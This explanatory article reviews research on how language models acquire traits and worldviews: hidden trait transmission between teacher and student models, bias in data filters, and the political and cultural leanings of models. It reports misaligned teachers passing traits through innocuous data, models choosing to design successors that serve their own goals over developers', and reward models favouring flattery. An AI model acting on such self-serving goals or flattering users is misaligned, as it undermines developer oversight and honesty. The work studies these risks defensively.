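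No student matched its teacher, and some transfers needed richer data. One teacher learned to predict the outputs of a random neural network. Its student picked up part of this skill from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but none of it from the words alone. No system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried made a model perform as well as the students at this task or at letter counting, so more than a simple preference can pass through unrelated data.

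A teacher can pass on a trait without writing the data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can reach a student that trains only on its own writing, through the scores a judge model gives that writing. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher also influenced students that learned from their own text, and filtering out 15 to 20 per cent of the samples didn't prevent this.

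### Putting the hidden trait into words

People and ordinary classifiers can't detect a teacher's preference for owls in the lists of numbers it writes, but investigators may be able to detect it using the teacher model itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves that, on average, the system prompt that produced a teacher's unfiltered replies makes them more probable than any other system prompt does. In principle, an investigator could therefore recover the prompt by searching for the text that makes the replies most probable.

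There are far too many possible texts to try, so SALVE, the study's method, takes a shortcut:

1. It puts 128 adjustable lists of numbers in place of a system prompt and uses gradient steps to make the data as probable as possible.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, which turns these numbers into sentences.
3. It builds the prompt one sentence at a time, testing 64 candidates in each round on 256 examples and keeping the best four.

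The researchers tried this five times on number lists from each of four teachers, which loved cats, dogs, eagles and owls respectively. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 attempts. LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model describe its adjusted numbers, succeeded in 17. Seven other methods failed every time, mostly producing gibberish or bland instructions. A model given SALVE's prompts named the animal 88 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the original prompts.

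SALVE sometimes found the trait in data that hadn't changed a student. Training the student differently could bring the trait out, so one harmless training run doesn't show that a dataset is harmless. The method is limited because it looks for a system prompt, and a skill such as predicting a random network may have no prompt that expresses it.

### Influence that nobody chose

The researchers gave the teacher model a love of owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. The preference altered the numbers as a by-product, without the model choosing them to persuade anyone. In pedagogical sampling, by contrast, a learner can gain by asking why the teacher picked these examples. Here the examples have no purpose for the student to work out, and a filter for persuasive or objectionable content finds nothing to remove.

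Such influence could easily happen by accident. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the safety organisation FAR.AI who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. A company might train a new version of a model on text from a flawed earlier one and check only the text. The flaw might last for several generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) finds that if a trait reaches the first student in a chain of models, it fades only slowly.

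The experiments are good evidence that a teacher's traits can pass through its data, but weaker evidence about how often this happens. Most students learned from a single teacher with a strong, deliberately induced trait. A commercial dataset mixes many sources, which might dilute any one teacher's signal, and a student with a different starting point from the teacher's would usually pick up much less of it. Because a shared starting point matters, a developer can learn more from knowing which model wrote the data than from reading it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, therefore recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from.

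## Whose worldview do human-curated training texts carry?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote without intending to teach a machine. Developers choose which of that text to train a model on, and later add example answers and ratings. A model's outlook could therefore come from the writers, the selection or the ratings.

### From a web page to a chatbot

A retired nurse's blog post about the village clinic where she worked can reach a model only if someone collects it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb, a widely used dataset, filter this archive. They drop web addresses on a list of adult sites and keep pages that a language-identification program scores at 0.65 or higher for English. They also remove near-duplicates and apply rules against repetitive or badly formed text, which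 leaves about 15 trillion tokens.

A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages rated as educational. A language model rated sample pages, and a smaller classifier learned to predict its ratings. Pages that score at least 3 total 1.3 trillion tokens, and those that score at least 2 total 5.4 trillion. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 therefore roughly quadruples the amount of text, and the added pages might include the nurse's post.

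If she writes in Spanish, her post goes into FineWeb-2, whose makers apply the same steps to many languages. *propella-1* (2026) compared six of those languages and found that the mix of content differed, especially in how commercial the pages were. A single quality threshold may therefore be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a team that tested the English educational classifier, then trained its own on Portuguese. The team avoided a general quality score because they considered "text quality" inherently ambiguous.

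Developers may also filter out toxic text. The makers of the open model Apertus do this, but they exempt FineWeb-Edu because they consider its educational filter selective enough (*Apertus*, 2025). After pretraining, developers choose the example answers and preference pairs for fine-tuning.

It is hard to find out whose texts survive all this. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to try to link the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 to countries. They succeeded for only 26 per cent, and warn that even these labels are weak evidence of where an author lives or what culture they belong to.

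### Whose writing passes the filter?

In 2020, OpenAI filtered training text for its model GPT-3 with a classifier that used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as examples of quality and learned to tell them from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers.

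Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each difference was modest. For instance, the average score was one percentage point higher where local homes cost twice as much. Together, though, the differences could be large. By the study's estimates, a newspaper in a fully urban county would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county if local homes also cost four times as much and the share of adults with degrees was 40 points higher. All the measured factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation in scores between schools.

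Subject and style also affected scores. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and writing in the first or second person lowered a score by five points.

Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the score depended far more on the question the student was answering than on the examiner's grade.

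The schools in the study all used one website template, so they are not a random sample. The researchers also did not train models on the filtered text, so the study shows whose writing this filter would keep but not how that changes a model's outlook.

Newer filters often replace the reference texts with a written definition of quality, which a language model applies to sample pages. Others still learn from reference texts. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that filters of this second kind work mainly by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep need not resemble the reference texts. These filters can also pick up irrelevant features, such as length. With one reference set, shorter texts scored higher, whereas the GPT-3 filter had favoured longer ones.

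*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) has since measured parts of this social skew again by running four filters on English web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. A list of sexual words that developers had used to clean training data flagged 77 per cent of sentences about transgender people and 49 per cent of those about people who are not transgender. It also flagged 99 per cent of sentences about Central Americans, while a classifier of toxic text flagged 8 per cent. These rates are high partly because the comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about people who are not transgender.

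Two students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure may be lower for ordinary web text.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested whether extending an English educational classifier to other languages adds cultural bias. Models trained on the tenth of pages it ranked highest did about as well on two benchmarks as models trained on pages chosen by a multilingual filter. This suggests the extension adds little bias, but both groups of models learned from filtered text, so they could share a bias. Neither study recorded the wealth or schooling of the writers, so the results don't show whether educational classifiers also favor text from prosperous cities, as the GPT-3 filter did.

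### Which people do models answer like?

To compare models with people, researchers often use the World Values Survey, which has collected people's views on religion, politics and family life in more than 90 countries since 1981. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known map that condenses ten of the survey's measures, such as national pride, trust in others and the importance of God, into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

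*The Economist* gave the survey to 25 leading models in 2026. The investor Tom Tunguz reports that most fell in the self-expression half of the map, though far apart from one another. Earlier studies found a similar tilt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites one in which five GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In another, seven models matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

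Czolgowski and Iyasele's own test measures how far a model's answers would have to move to match those of real people. Say a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Half of a group answers "strongly agree", the other half answers "agree", and the model always answers "disagree". Half of the model's answers would have to move two steps and the other half one step. The average move is 1.5 steps out of a possible three, which gives a distance of 0.5.

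Researchers told an American, a Polish and a Chinese model to answer as 63 kinds of person, defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the models favoured its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3, was furthest from Chinese respondents, at a distance of 0.436. It was also by far the smallest of the three, which may partly explain its poor result.

A developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict a model's political answers either. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China, and some of the Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights.

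Many studies place models left of centre, but Karlgren (2026), in *Forskare*, reports a test at Chalmers University in Sweden that placed five of six models in the political middle. These findings need not conflict, because the political middle may differ between Sweden and the United States.

The result also depends on the language researchers use. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave four models 260 survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model. *Clash of Languages* (2026) finds that a model's political neutral point shifts with the language of the prompt, but no language has a fixed lean because the direction of the shift varies by topic.

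Instructions can also change the worldview a model expresses. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a survey with 119 possible positions on matters such as human nature and the purpose of life. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care shifted more than half of these positions.

Careful studies therefore repeat each question many times. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, put each of 239 political statements to a model in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* doesn't use questionnaires. It makes models choose between two people, companies or countries thousands of times, and uses the choices to rank what they value. Neither method shows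 where a model's answers came from.

### Text, selection or ratings?

Ceron and colleagues also classified samples of the training data of three open models. The pretraining data had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although only about 5 per cent of documents leaned either way. In the example conversations used to fine-tune the model OLMo 3, the ratio was 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, the average correlation between the positions in the documents and those of the models was 0.88.

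This close match doesn't show that the documents caused the models' views. The pretraining datasets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so each model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that filtering has little effect on a dataset's overall political direction. The datasets could also be similar because their makers all filtered in similar ways.

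Comparing models from different companies can't separate these causes, because the models differ in their text, filters, example answers and ratings. Comparing two versions of one model is more informative. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked their eight models whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the models' average scores were below those of 5,171 human adults on all four. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 scored within the human range on three of the four and just below it on "enticing". The version fine-tuned as an assistant scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive".

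Pretraining text can't explain that difference, since both versions learned from the same text. But the fine-tuning combined example answers, answers selected by a reward model, and preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three made the assistant gloomier.

The evidence conflicts on whether models' political leanings come from pretraining or fine-tuning. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by David Rozado in which pretrained models were fairly neutral and left-leaning answers appeared after fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues compared the two stages in only one model, OLMo 3, and found that the pretrained version already leaned the same way as the fine-tuned ones, though less strongly. Pretrained models often fail to follow a questionnaire's instructions, and inconsistent answers average out to what looks like neutrality.

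### Changing only the writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training text said about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included more high-quality material. For one model, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister machines, about 9 per cent of the web text. For two others, they added invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved well or badly when the stakes were high. These additions made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

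The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. In one, the model could design its successor to serve its developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

| Writing about AI in the training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
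|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text, which is selection in the strict sense, lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 to 18 points. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, but they also explained why the AI had rejected the bad option, so they were closer to lessons in good conduct than to bare examples.

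All four models then received the same assistant training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with added documents about well-behaved AI. After this training, the model with added documents about badly behaved AI also chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train away.

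This is good evidence that a small share of pretraining text can affect what a model later chooses. But the models were small by current standards, the researchers trained each version only once, and the questions offered just two options. The safety examples in the assistant training dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, so training aimed at the tested situations might have closed more of the gap. The added documents also lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four points.

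### From biased ratings to selected answers

Ratings usually reach a model through a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score answers. Developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it has already learned from other text before it sees any ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, in one word.

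The ten words that the Gemma-based reward models scored highest included, on average, five about relationships, such as "love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. The difference remained when both kinds of model learned from the same preference pairs in the same way, and it was already present in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave these words. Identical ratings can therefore produce reward models with different values. But Llama and Gemma differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show whether the available text, the filters or something else in pretraining was responsible.

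A reward model can in turn select training examples. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had reward models pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers to each question, then fine-tuned language models on only the chosen answers, without their scores.

In one experiment, the task was to recommend a job to a person, choosing between one held mostly by women and one held mostly by men. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the job that fitted the gender stereotype, and trained ordinary reward models on these labels.

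The more labels the researchers altered, the more often the fine-tuned models recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the fine-tuning data covered only jobs. Suppose half of the candidate answers fit the stereotype but 70 per cent of the winning answers do. A model that imitates the winning answers will learn to give stereotypical advice about 70 per cent of the time, even if each one seems reasonable on its own.

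Another kind of reward model passed on little of this bias. It scored answers on written criteria derived from the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. One criterion measured whether advice changed with a person's gender, but none showed which gender the change favoured. The reward model could therefore learn the stereotype only through other criteria that happened to correlate with it.

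Gaebler and colleagues also shifted models' politics by changing how much weight the criteria for selecting answers gave to liberal and conservative arguments. After fine-tuning on the selected answers, the models' politics varied about as widely as those of existing models, and the shift extended to political topics left out of the fine-tuning.

These experiments isolate the effect of selection well, but they don't show how much bias ordinary ratings pass on, because the researchers planted the gender bias and made sure that the candidate answers varied. An unplanned bias did appear when Gemma ranked answers according to Anthropic's principles. The reward model fitted to its rankings rewarded flattering agreement, which the principles discourage.

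### Is any selection neutral?

Gururangan and colleagues argue that no collection of text can suit every purpose. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people have written, and any definition of quality values some ways of writing over others. Using unfiltered web text wouldn't help, because some people publish far more online than others. Ceron and colleagues also consider political neutrality impossible. They point out that giving every opinion an equal place could mean including defences of Nazism.

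Correcting a model for some groups can leave others the worst served. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five groups it had matched worst. Its match with all five improved, and the measured mismatch fell by 16.8 per cent. But the worst-matched groups were then older Chinese people rather than older Americans.

Some selections are still better than others. A filter can fail at the job its makers gave it, and people with different politics can agree that it failed. Most readers would find a quality filter a poor guide if it scored unreliable news as highly as reliable news. The filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested removed many harmless sentences about minorities and often missed explicit hate speech and private information. A better filter could make fewer errors of both kinds.

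Developers can also publish which texts they kept and why, as Ceron and colleagues recommend, so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its data. They can test several filters before choosing one. If two filters produce equally capable models but only one discards most writing from rural areas, the other is easier to defend.
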